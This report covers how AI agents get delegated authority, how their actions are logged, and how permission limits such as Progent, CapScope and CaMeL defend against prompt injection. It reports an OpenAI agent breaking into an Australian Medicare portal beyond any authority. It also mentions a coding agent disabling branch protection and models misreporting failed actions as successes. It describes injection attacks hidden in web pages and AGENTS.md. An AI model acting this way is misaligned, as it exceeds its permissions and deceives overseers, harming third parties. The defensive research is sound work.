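Privacy advocates worry that companies will remove these interruptions because they make assistants less convenient. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* uses "friction" to mean the user's consent, involvement and knowledge of what the assistant needs. A prompt is annoying partly because it makes the user take a decision that belongs to her. The group wants access to be brief and minimal, and it opposes interfaces that let users accept everything at once, which would seem to rule out "Confirm all". In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, it also objects that OpenAI leaves users to work out the trade-offs of sharing their data, even though it requires confirmation before "consequential actions".

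Product designers reply that prompts don't protect users' consent if nobody reads them. On this view, a good automatic checker replaces careless clicks more often than considered decisions. Too many prompts can also leave people with no protection, because they turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

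The evidence supports the designers' position on the number of prompts, at least for people who face a great many. It doesn't show that a checker can replace consent. A checker can judge whether reading someone's private messages is dangerous or useful for the task, but that person may object even if it is both safe and useful. Anthropic's experiment measured how many dangerous commands got through, so it provides little evidence about such objections.

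The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Privacy International asks for "critical choke-points" before potentially damaging actions such as sharing data, which is a form of asking the user when the risk is above a certain level. The remaining dispute is over who sets that level, and whether the user can see and change it. A company that sells an assistant gains from fewer interruptions, so it has a reason to class doubtful actions as low-risk.

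The operations manager could reasonably let the assistant read and draft within stated limits. It would ask before it sends, pays, deletes or shares private data, and each prompt would name the recipient, the amount or the files. If she is asleep when a question comes up, the assistant should do only what she can still change. The dinner agent, for instance, could reserve a table that is free to cancel and leave the one that needs a deposit until morning.

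## Recording which agent acted and on whose authority

When an assistant works overnight, its owner may need to find out what it did, and a customer or colleague may want to know who allowed it. What they can learn depends on what the services involved recorded at the time.

### One email in two logs

Suppose the operations manager's invoice agent sends a customer a payment reminder from her mailbox at 2:14 a.m. on November 3. The mail provider could log it in either of two ways:

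| Log entry | Under impersonation | Under delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14 | 02:14 |
| Account | manager@example.com | manager@example.com |
| Acted by | manager@example.com | invoice-agent, version 3 |
| Action | Sent one message | Sent one message |

Under impersonation, an agent acts through the user's login, so the provider sees only the user. Delegation gives the agent limited authority and its own identity. Suppose version 3 of a manager's agent emails a customer the wrong amount. The customer receives the same email in both cases, but the impersonation log suggests that the manager made the mistake herself. With the delegation log, she can identify which agent to stop and search for everything else that version 3 sent.

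With an ordinary OAuth connection, the provider knows which company's software holds the token but not which agent used it. The log might show "ChatGPT", but a company with six ChatGPT agents couldn't tell from that entry which one wrote to the customer.

Under delegation, the token itself names both the user and the agent. A token for the reminder might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
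  "aud": "https://mail.example.com",
  "sub": "manager@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-v3" },
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "iat": 1793672040,
  "exp": 1793672940,
  "jti": "7f3a91"
}
```

- `iss` is the issuer, the authorization server that created the token.
- `aud` is the audience, the service the token is for. A calendar service should refuse this one.
- `sub` is the subject, the user whose authority the agent is using.
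- `act` is the actor, the agent using that authority. The `sub` inside it is the agent's own identifier, which here includes its version.
- `scope` covers sending mail and nothing else.
- `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970. They are 900 seconds apart, so this token lasts 15 minutes.
- `jti` is a unique identifier for the token. An investigator can use it to match an entry in the provider's log with one in the assistant's.

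The authorization server signs the token, so the mail provider can detect any change to it. The signature doesn't show that the manager wanted this particular reminder sent.

### Exchanging one token for another

An agent can get a token like this through token exchange, which the internet standard RFC 8693 has defined since 2020. For the reminder, it would work like this:

1. The manager signs in and connects her mailbox, which leaves the assistant's software with a token that represents her. The standard calls this the subject token.
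2. The invoice agent obtains a credential of its own, the actor token, which shows which agent it is.
3. The agent's software sends both tokens to the authorization server and names the service and scope it wants.
4. The server checks that both tokens are genuine and that its rules let this agent act for this user. The manager's token can include a field called `may_act`, which names who may act for her.
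5. The server issues a new token with the manager in `sub` and the agent in `act`.
6. The agent presents the new token to the mail provider, which checks the signature, audience, expiry and scope. It can then log both names.

The actor token is optional. If the software leaves it out, the server can issue a token that names only the manager, which is impersonation again. Even if a vendor says its product supports token exchange, the logs may therefore not identify the agent, so it also matters whether the tokens contain `act` and whether the provider logs it.

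### Adding a sub-agent

Agents increasingly pass parts of a job to other agents. Say the invoice agent asks a records agent to look up the customer's balance in a database. The software repeats the exchange, this time with the invoice agent's token as the subject token and the records agent's credential as the actor token. The identity fields of the new token would be:

```json
{
  "sub": "manager@example.com",
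  "act": {
    "sub": "records-agent-v1",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-v3" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` is the agent making the request now, and the one nested inside it is the agent that came before. The server can also narrow the scope at each exchange. Each service along the way can check some facts and has to trust others for the rest:

| Service | What it can verify | What it takes on trust |
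|---|---|---|
| Authorization server | Both incoming tokens are genuine, and its rules allow this pairing | The agent is doing what the manager asked |
| Mail provider | The invoice agent may send mail for the manager until 02:29 | She wanted this message, to this customer |
| Customer database | The records agent may read for the manager | The issuer's account of the earlier steps |

Under the standard, the database must base its decision on the user, the current actor and the token's other top-level fields. The nested names are for information only. They help someone reconstruct events afterwards, but the invoice agent hasn't signed anything to confirm that it passed on the job.

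A developer can also skip the second exchange and give the records agent a copy of the invoice agent's token. The lookup will work, but the database will log it under the invoice agent. The records agent is then impersonating the invoice agent, and nothing in the token shows this.

### Proposals for agent identity

The OpenID Foundation paper that treats agents as client applications also calls for replacing impersonation with explicit delegation. South wants services to authenticate both the agent's software and the user, and to record what the user meant to delegate. The paper recommends that services leave access decisions to a dedicated authorization server instead of each writing its own rules. A company can then manage agents through the same sign-in system it uses for staff.

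By South's account, the existing standards work well inside one organisation while the user is present. They may fall short when an agent crosses between organisations, works after the user has left or serves several people at once. Several gaps affect the record directly:

- The Model Context Protocol has no full standard for the next hop, where the connector's own server signs in to a service such as Salesforce. Developers often build this part themselves, so a carefully issued identity may go no further than the connector.
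- The protocol's approach to scale let any client register itself and receive credentials. This produces large numbers of anonymous clients, and an agent's name in a log is of little use if nobody can trace it to a responsible company.
- An agent may alternate between working for a user and working on its own account. The log needs to show which it was doing at the time.
- No widely used protocol supports an agent shared by a group.

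The missing support for groups affects the manager's Slack agent. When Dan asks it to send a message from her mailbox, even a well-made token, with the manager in `sub` and the agent in `act`, has no standard place for Dan. Whoever runs the agent has to record him separately as the requester.

Earlier in 2025, South and different co-authors made a more specific proposal in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. It uses three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies and describes the agent, and a delegation token links the two and sets limits on what the agent may do. A service could then check the delegation as a separate document. Someone still has to turn a vague request into accurate limits, because a correctly signed token can contain badly chosen ones.

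The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to individual calls to a tool or another agent, according to Zhou and Zhang's survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026). That would make a log entry more informative, because the credential would cover one call rather than several hours of calls.

Zhou and Zhang also list what such schemes depend on. Identity schemes need an organisation that everyone trusts to identify agents, and a shared understanding of what a grant means. Schemes that pass limited credentials along a chain need someone to choose the right limits and every service to verify the credentials, because one service that skips the check weakens the whole chain. Signed credentials provide evidence for a decision, but the services still have to enforce that decision.

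Another scheme in the survey, SUDP, binds the user's approval to a standardised description of one operation. Separate software called a custodian holds the login credentials, checks the approval and carries out only the matching operation. If the manager approved a reminder for $400 and the agent tried to send one for $4,000, the custodian would refuse. With an ordinary log, an investigator would have to compare the approval with the action afterwards, and could find the mismatch only if both entries were detailed enough.

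### Browser agents and the missing field

None of these schemes covers an agent that uses a website through a person's existing login. South says such agents bypass all the traditional authorization controls on APIs, the interfaces that sites provide for other software.

When the manager signs in to a supplier's site, the site gives her browser a session cookie. The browser sends that cookie with every page request, including those that Claude in Chrome makes. The agent never contacts an authorization server, so no server issues a token with an `act` field. The supplier's log lists the agent's 60 invoice downloads under the manager's account.

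The site can also check the user-agent string, a short label that browsers send to identify the software making the request. An AI browser could use it to show that an agent is active, but the label is voluntary and any program can send any text. South argues for robust authentication of web agents, partly because sites that can't tell agents from people may lock down the open web.

Companies also have reasons not to identify their agents. A site that can recognise an agent can block it, and this was central to the main court case on whether a user's permission is enough.

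### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser whose AI agent, the Assistant, can shop for the user. Amazon objected both before and after Comet's release, according to Judge Milan Smith's (2026) opinion for the federal appeals court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

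Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising, the law firm Jones Day reported in *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

The central question was whose permission counts. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. The JOLT Digest, from a Harvard law journal, explains that she treated the user's consent and the platform's authorization as separate, and that Amazon had withdrawn its authorization.

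Chesney relied on a 2016 case in which Facebook sued Power Ventures, a site that combined people's social media contacts. Power's users had let it send messages through their Facebook accounts, but the appeals court held Power liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop.

On August 4 the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, set Chesney's order aside because it thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers, as the hacking law requires. Comet runs on the user's machine. The Assistant sends screenshots from there to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The court reasoned that the user gains access with the help of the Assistant, which "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It did not decide that the user's permission was enough.

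The court found that neither side's preferred precedent fit exactly. In the Facebook case, the judges had assumed without discussion that Power had gained access, and had focused on authorization. Perplexity cited a case about a browser extension that passively collected what Facebook showed its users, but the Assistant does more than that. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

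Smith limited the ruling to the meaning of access under the two hacking laws, on the evidence then before the court. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as under tort law, which covers civil wrongs. They also said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

The ruling depends partly on Perplexity's servers not contacting the website. Some other agents use a browser in the cloud, so the AI company's computers do contact the website, and a court might treat those agents differently. Where an assistant runs, which is one of the questions in the inventory, could therefore have legal as well as technical consequences.

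Amazon asked for a rehearing. The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request, arguing that the ruling created "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The association also thought the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant.

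In the latest ruling, on September 10, the appeals court rejected Amazon's request and left the August decision in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). Comet can keep shopping on Amazon for now. The courts have ruled only on a temporary order, and the case continues.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon has since switched from hacking law to contract law, both against Perplexity and against Meta's assistant, Muse. On the evening of September 20, Amazon began blocking Muse. People who sent Muse to shop got a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent breaches the conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed". The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

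Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta has said that passwords and payment methods go into secure storage that Muse can use without seeing its contents. If both accounts are accurate, the dispute is about whether a company may hold customers' credentials even when its model can't read them.

The court's reasoning protects users less than it may seem to. If the user is the one who accesses the site, the site owner's obvious recourse is the user's contract with the site. The operations manager has her suppliers' permission to download invoices, but possibly not to have an agent do it. She should check their terms before relying on Claude in Chrome, and ask any supplier whose terms are unclear.

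### What a useful log holds

A good log lets someone who wasn't there answer who asked, which agent acted, what allowed it and what happened. The example entries in this table continue the case of Dan using the manager's Slack agent. The last column compares them with the events that OpenAI says its workspace-agent logs contained as of April 29, 2026:

| What to record | Example | OpenAI's description |
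|---|---|---|
| User | Dan asked; the manager owns the mailbox | Analytics count each agent's users, but the list of events has no entry for the requester |
| Agent and version | Customer agent, version 3 | Covered by lifecycle events and a log of every change to an agent |
| Surface | Slack, support channel | Not listed separately |
| Triggering instruction | Dan's message, with a link to it | Stored data can include prompts; the log lists changes to triggers |
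| Grant used | The manager's mail connection, with permission to send | An event for "connector OAuth resolution" probably covers this |
| Approval | None needed, because the manager chose "Never ask" | Not listed |
| Action | Send a message to the customer | Connector call requested |
| Result | Sent, with the provider's message number | Connector call completed |

The most important missing entry is the one for approval. An investigator needs to know whether a person approved the action, a model approved it automatically, or it needed no approval. In the Slack example, she also needs the date the manager turned off the prompt, because that decision let the message go out.

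OpenAI also offers traces of every run and the full configuration of every agent, which may contain items missing from its list, such as the requester and the approval. A quick way to check is to have a colleague run the agent once from Slack, export the log and try to fill in the table from it.

OpenAI writes the log as files that nobody can edit afterwards, which is useful after cases such as the coding agent that switched branch protection off and on again. It aims to have 99% of events in the log within 30 minutes, which is soon enough to investigate but much too late to stop an email. The system may deliver the same event more than once, with an identifier for spotting duplicates. Someone who counts rows without removing the duplicates might conclude that the agent wrote to a customer twice.

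These exports are available to eligible Enterprise and Edu customers and cover only activity on OpenAI's side. The mail provider keeps its own log, which in this example may attribute the message to the manager. An investigator needs both logs, because OpenAI's can link the message to the agent and perhaps to Dan, while the provider's can confirm that the message left the mailbox.

A small company without these exports can keep a simpler record. The manager could have the agent's software add a row to a spreadsheet for every message sent, payment made or file deleted, recording the eight items in the table. The agent shouldn't be able to edit earlier rows. The record is also more reliable if the software that performs the action writes the row, because a model summarising its own work can report a failed action as successful.

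If the log copies Dan's instruction, anyone who can read the log can also read any private details in it, such as a customer's medical reason for paying late. A link to the message is safer, because the message can have its own access rules.

### The Medicare portal

The identity schemes above assume that an agent acts on somebody's authority and under its own name. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website without anyone's authority, and its operator learned of the break-in from OpenAI nearly three months later.

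OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported that the government said the agent reached both public and non-public files there.

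OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency in charge, that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said its own review found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

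News of the breach travelled slowly:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented it by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies have heard | 92 |

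Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported that officials were angry at how long OpenAI took to disclose the breach. OpenAI caused most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to find the incident, in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and another 29 days to tell Services Australia. It sent the message to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Government staff then took more than a week to report it to their superiors.

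OpenAI evidently had records, since it could reconstruct what happened. The delay occurred because nobody reviewed them in time. A company that logs everything its agents do should also decide who reads the log, how often, and whom to call when an agent has entered someone else's system. A named security contact would probably have worked better than a public inbox.

Delegation tokens couldn't have helped Services Australia, because the agent never presented one. An agent that breaks in has no reason to identify itself, so its operator may be the only party able to connect the break-in with the agent. This is a reason to require operators to notify the people affected, even if identity standards improve.

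Nobody seems to have publicly blamed the person who typed the research request. Attention went to OpenAI, which built the agent, ran it without its usual safeguards and controlled the records. The Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the incident has strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027. These accounts describe only political consequences so far, with no court ruling on liability.

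### Surveys of ownership and auditing

Most companies didn't build the agents they run. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio argues that responsibility still lies with the organisation that switched the agent on, and that "the vendor is never the answer". He thinks the business leader who approved the agent's use should own the outcome, while the security chief should own the limits on access and the means of stopping the agent. This is a sensible way to fill in the inventory's owner column. His claim that courts have been consistent about who is responsible goes too far, because the Ninth Circuit expressly declined to settle who answers for an agent outside the hacking laws.

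Nandakumara was commenting on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, which Zorz (2026) reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. In the survey, 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

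If all the respondents answered both questions, at least 21% of organisations have removed prior approval for some actions and also can't confirm a full audit, because the 70% in the first group and the 51% in the second add up to 121%. The real overlap is probably larger.

The 70% could include organisations where only one routine task no longer needs approval, because that would be enough for a "yes". Illumio sells software that limits which systems can connect to each other, so its commentary on a survey that favours outside limits deserves some caution.

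Other surveys, including the EMA one that Mascellino reported, point the same way and have similar interests behind them:

| Survey | Who answered | Sponsor or publisher | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026, reported by Zorz | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Commentary from Illumio | 49% can audit every action |
| EMA, *Agents Without Guardrails* | 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 staff | Cequence Security | 65% have seen an agent act out of scope |
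| SailPoint, 2025 | 353 IT professionals with security duties | SailPoint | Nearly half don't fully know what their agents access |

Cequence sells security for AI agents, and SailPoint sells software for managing who has access to what. TechInformed splits EMA's 65% into 29% who reported a measurable effect on the organisation and 36% who reported a near miss that they caught in time. With 202 respondents, the 65% has a margin of error of about 6.6 percentage points either way, even if the sample was random.

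Just over a third of the EMA respondents knew of no out-of-scope action, and only 1% said they were unsure, which is surprisingly few. TechRadar's *Love and hate* reports that almost half of SailPoint's respondents lacked full knowledge of what their agents were accessing. The surveys asked different people, so the results can't be combined directly, but some of the organisations that reported no incidents may have had no way to detect one.

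All these figures come from managers describing their own organisations, and they don't show how many agents have a named owner. A more convincing study would choose a random agent action from last month and ask the company to identify who requested it, the agent's version, the permission grant and the approval.

### NIST and the EU AI Act

Official bodies have started to address agent identity, but neither the US nor the EU has a general rule requiring logs to show which agent acted. In February 2026 a centre at NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. The centre proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents, and asked for comments on identifying agents, authorizing them and linking their actions to a person. The paper is a research proposal and places no obligations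 on companies.

The EU AI Act is binding, but its main oversight and logging duties apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. An assistant that screens job applications would generally be high-risk because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, while one that drafts payment reminders normally would not.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, including by overriding the output and stopping the system. The measures must suit the risks and the context. The Article is narrower than some vendors suggest on their pages. It doesn't require a person to approve every action an agent takes, and it contains nothing about OAuth or delegation tokens.

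Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 12 sets out specific contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, whose logs must identify the people who checked the results. A company with a high-risk recruitment agent therefore still has to decide whether to log the agent's version, who made the request and which permission grant the agent acted under.

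Under the EU AI Act as passed in 2024, most duties for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A vendor's page that gives only the 2026 date may be out of date, so companies should rely on the current consolidated text in the EU's official law database.

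## Limiting an agent's access to the task

A good log shows what an agent did with its access, but only afterwards. Giving the agent less access can prevent some of the harm, and the obvious amount to give is what the current task needs. The procedure has four steps:

1. State the task before the agent reads any page, email or file that a stranger could have written.
2. Derive the smallest set of actions and data that would complete it.
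3. Issue authority for that set only, with an expiry time.
4. Check every tool call outside the model. Ordinary software compares each call with the authority and refuses any call that the authority doesn't cover.

Checking each call against the task's permissions works even if nobody recognises an attack. If hidden text on a restaurant's page leads an agent arranging dinner to try to email someone, the call fails unless the permissions for that task include email. The check has to happen outside the model because the model has read the hidden text and may be following it.

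Step 2 involves more than choosing tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which software can limit an agent. It can restrict which tools the agent sees, allow a tool only when the current step needs it, restrict the arguments of the call (such as the recipient or the amount), limit how much of the result goes back to the model, and limit what a sub-agent receives. An OAuth scope usually limits only the kind of action. For example, it may allow an agent to send mail without limiting who receives it.

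### Restrictions that a holder can't remove

In step 3, an agent may hand part of the task to another agent. Attenuation is useful here because it lets authority shrink but never grow as it is passed along. Token exchange can also narrow authority, but the software has to contact the authorization server each time. Macaroons, a kind of token that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the holder add restrictions without contacting a server.

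A Macaroon contains an identifier, a readable list of restrictions called caveats, and one signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a piece of text to produce a short code. Anyone who has the key and the text can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. The signature builds up like this:

```
sig0   = HMAC(key, identifier)
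sig(i) = HMAC(sig(i-1), caveat i)
```

Only the issuer knows the original key. Each signature serves as the key for the next, and the token carries only the latest signature.

The holder adds a restriction, called a caveat, by computing an HMAC of it with the current signature as the key, then replacing the old signature with the result. To remove caveat 2 from a token with two caveats, the holder would need sig1, the signature from before caveat 2 was added. The token contains only sig2, and recovering sig1 from it would mean reversing HMAC. Deleting or editing the caveat's text also fails, because the issuer recomputes the whole chain from its own key and the text it receives, and the result won't match the token's signature.

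Narrowing a token protects against someone who received only the narrower token. Whoever narrowed it may still have the wider one, which is often useful. In *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026), a design for systems of several agents, the coordinating agent keeps its own token and makes a separate narrow copy for each helper.

### Limits for the restaurant booking

Suppose the user asks for a table for six one evening next week and agrees to a deposit of up to $60. The assistant's software issues a token with five caveats. The agent then hands the search for restaurants to a sub-agent, and adds three more caveats to the copy it passes on:

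| Limit | Agent's token | Sub-agent's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Free or busy only, evenings of December 7–11 | No access |
| Site | tables.example.com | tables.example.com |
| Actions | Search, reserve, pay a deposit | Search |
| Deposit | Up to $60 | Can't pay |
| Expiry | 9:00 p.m. today | 6:15 p.m. today |

The chain for the sub-agent's copy, with the middle of the list left out, is:

```
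sig0 = HMAC(key,  "booking-71")
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "calendar: free/busy, evenings, Dec 7-11")
...
sig5 = HMAC(sig4, "expires 21:00")
sig6 = HMAC(sig5, "actions: search")
sig7 = HMAC(sig6, "calendar: none")
sig8 = HMAC(sig7, "expires 18:15")
```

The software checks all eight caveats on every call, so when two cover the same thing, the stricter one applies. The sub-agent doesn't need access to the calendar because the main agent can tell it that Thursday is free. The sub-agent also does the riskiest reading, because it opens pages written by strangers. If a page contains a hidden instruction to pay a $60 deposit and the sub-agent tries to follow it, the payment fails, although the main agent could have made the same payment.

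The calendar provider and the restaurant site probably won't accept Macaroons. For such services, Veski and colleagues put a proxy between the agent and the service. The proxy has the Macaroon verified, then makes the call in the service's own format. In the dinner example, the proxy would need an ordinary OAuth token for the calendar. Anyone who broke into the proxy could use everything in that token's scope, so it still makes sense to choose the provider's availability scope for it.

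The deposit limit also doesn't cap total spending, because a caveat can't keep a running total. If the main agent let two sub-agents each pay up to $60, they could spend $120 between them without either breaking a rule. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem with purchases. They propose a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the allowance before spending it, with the allowance checked and reserved in one indivisible step. They also propose giving each payment an identifier that stays the same when an agent retries after a timeout, so the service can recognise a duplicate.

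### Who or what chooses the limits

Macaroons carry limits but don't choose them. Several recent systems try to automate that choice.

MiniScope works from the agent's plan, a list of the calls it expects to make. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, first record which calls each OAuth scope allows. A solver then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan:

minimise Σ cost(s) · x(s)

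x(s) is 1 if the system requests scope s and 0 if it doesn't. Every call in the plan needs at least one requested scope that allows it. Each scope has a weight based on how many calls it allows. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a worse set of scopes, because one scope may cover several calls. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 available calls can be reached through more than one branch of scopes.

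The user approves any scopes the agent doesn't already have. MiniScope keeps the real credentials away from the agent and attaches them only to calls that pass its check. When given the same job, leading models from 2025 found the smallest set of scopes only 70–83% of the time, and most of their errors were requests for too much access. Newer models may do better, but there is little reason to use one for this step, since MiniScope adds only about 1–6% to the running time.

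Conseca, Progent and CapScope use a language model to write the limits from the user's request. In Conseca, described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), the model receives the request and information that the developer has decided to trust, such as a list of colleagues' addresses, but not the contents of emails. Ordinary code then enforces the model's policy, and each rule comes with a short reason that a person can check.

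Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, also let a model revise the rules as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows and P′ is the proposed replacement, Progent accepts the change automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change counts as a narrowing only if the new policy allows no call that the old one refused. A solver checks this without relying on a model's judgement. Any other change counts as an expansion and goes to an approver, usually the user. A hostile email might lead the model to propose a new permission, but it can't cause the solver to classify an expansion as a narrowing.

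In CapScope, which is for coding agents, a model sees the request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and proposes a limit on permissions for the whole task. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) then give each sub-agent only some of the permissions within that limit. For example, the sub-agent that runs the tests can't edit the source code, but the one that fixes the bug can.

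CAPMAS uses search to choose which permissions to give an agent. It compares the request with descriptions of all the available permissions and puts the closest matches into a Macaroon. In tests with up to 3,176 permissions, it retrieved everything a request needed about 90% of the time. It also cut the permissions handed out by more than 99.5% compared with passing on everything the user had, which would leave fewer than 16 out of 3,176.

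Veski and colleagues also emphasise speed. Adding a restriction took about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 0.3 milliseconds for token exchange. But a complete request took 10.8 seconds on average, of which the models took about 10, so a user would hardly notice the difference today.

The systems differ in what they do when the task turns out to need more:

| System | Where the limits come from | What they restrict | If the task needs more |
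|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | The agent's plan | OAuth scopes | Asks the user |
| Conseca | The request and trusted information | Tool calls and their arguments | Refuses and gives the reason |
| Progent | The request, then results during the task | Tool calls and their arguments | Sends the expansion for approval |
| CapScope | The request and file names | Files and commands, per sub-agent | Refuses, or asks the user |
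| CAPMAS | The request | Service permissions, narrowed per agent | Refuses |

### What the tests found

Progent has the broadest evaluation of attacks. The evaluation uses AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which some of the data contains injected instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

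The Progent paper compared its system with other defenses on the AgentDojo benchmark. These included repeating the user's request after every tool call, marking outside text as data, and using models trained to detect prompt injections. Another defense removed every tool the task didn't seem to need. This is close to least privilege, but it ignores the arguments passed to a tool, so it allows either all uses of that tool or none. It let through more attacks than Progent and blocked more useful work.

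Most of Progent's benefit came from its initial policy, which cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5% without any later changes. Allowing updates lowered the rate to 1.0%, with the researchers automatically approving every expansion of the policy to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a real user would see few approval requests.

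GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones resist injections better. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, Progent still reduced the attack success rate by more than 90%, from 6.8% to 0.5%.

CapScope's test shows more clearly why dividing up access matters. Agents had to fix a bug in each of five small Python projects. The researchers hid the same kind of instruction in five places, such as a README file or the output of a test, and ran every combination three times under four sets of rules:

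| Rules | Attacks that worked | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions gave almost no protection, because the hidden instructions were for ordinary steps such as writing to a project file. A policy written for the task helped somewhat. But fixing the bug requires editing source code, so a shared policy has to let every sub-agent edit it, including the one that reads the hostile text. CapScope could deny that sub-agent permission to edit. The model still proposed the injected action in 34 of CapScope's 75 runs, so the software, rather than the model, was stopping the attacks.

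All three successful attacks were hidden in AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that the agent loads automatically. Each hiding place had 15 runs, so attacks in that file still worked a fifth of the time.

CapScope also more than doubled the average running time, partly because agents kept retrying actions it had refused. In two of its seven failed repairs, the limits left out permission to edit the code. In two more, the agents didn't pass the edit to the sub-agent that could make it, and in the other three they fixed the bug but ran out of time. The test covered only five small projects and one model, and long jobs would probably run into missing permissions more often.

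Conseca's evaluation is closer to a demonstration. The agent completed an average of 14 of 20 invented office tasks with no policy, 12 with Conseca and none with a fixed policy that blocked all changes. Conseca also blocked an injected request to forward emails about security problems, except when the user had asked the agent to carry out tasks in urgent emails.

Each research team ran its own tests on its system, and the results can't be ranked against each other. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed criteria. It recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, delay and demands on the user, as well as attacks stopped.

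### Keeping instructions apart from data

In most of these systems, hostile text still reaches the model that chooses the agent's actions, and the software limits what that model can do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the text away from the planning model altogether. For the dinner, it would work like this:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in Python: get the free evenings, search for restaurants, extract the details from each page, choose one and book it.
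2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the pages and supplies the details.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It keeps track of where each value came from and checks the rules before every tool call.

Hidden text on a page can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw the page. The text can still supply a false detail, such as a glowing description, that might lead the agent to book a worse restaurant.

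Tracking where values come from also deals with harmful combinations of permitted steps. For instance, if the rules mark calendar data as private, the interpreter can keep it out of the booking form's "special requests" box. CapScope can't do this, and Bouras and colleagues say that a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the approach to several agents, calls the loss of usefulness modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and reduces what the agent can do.

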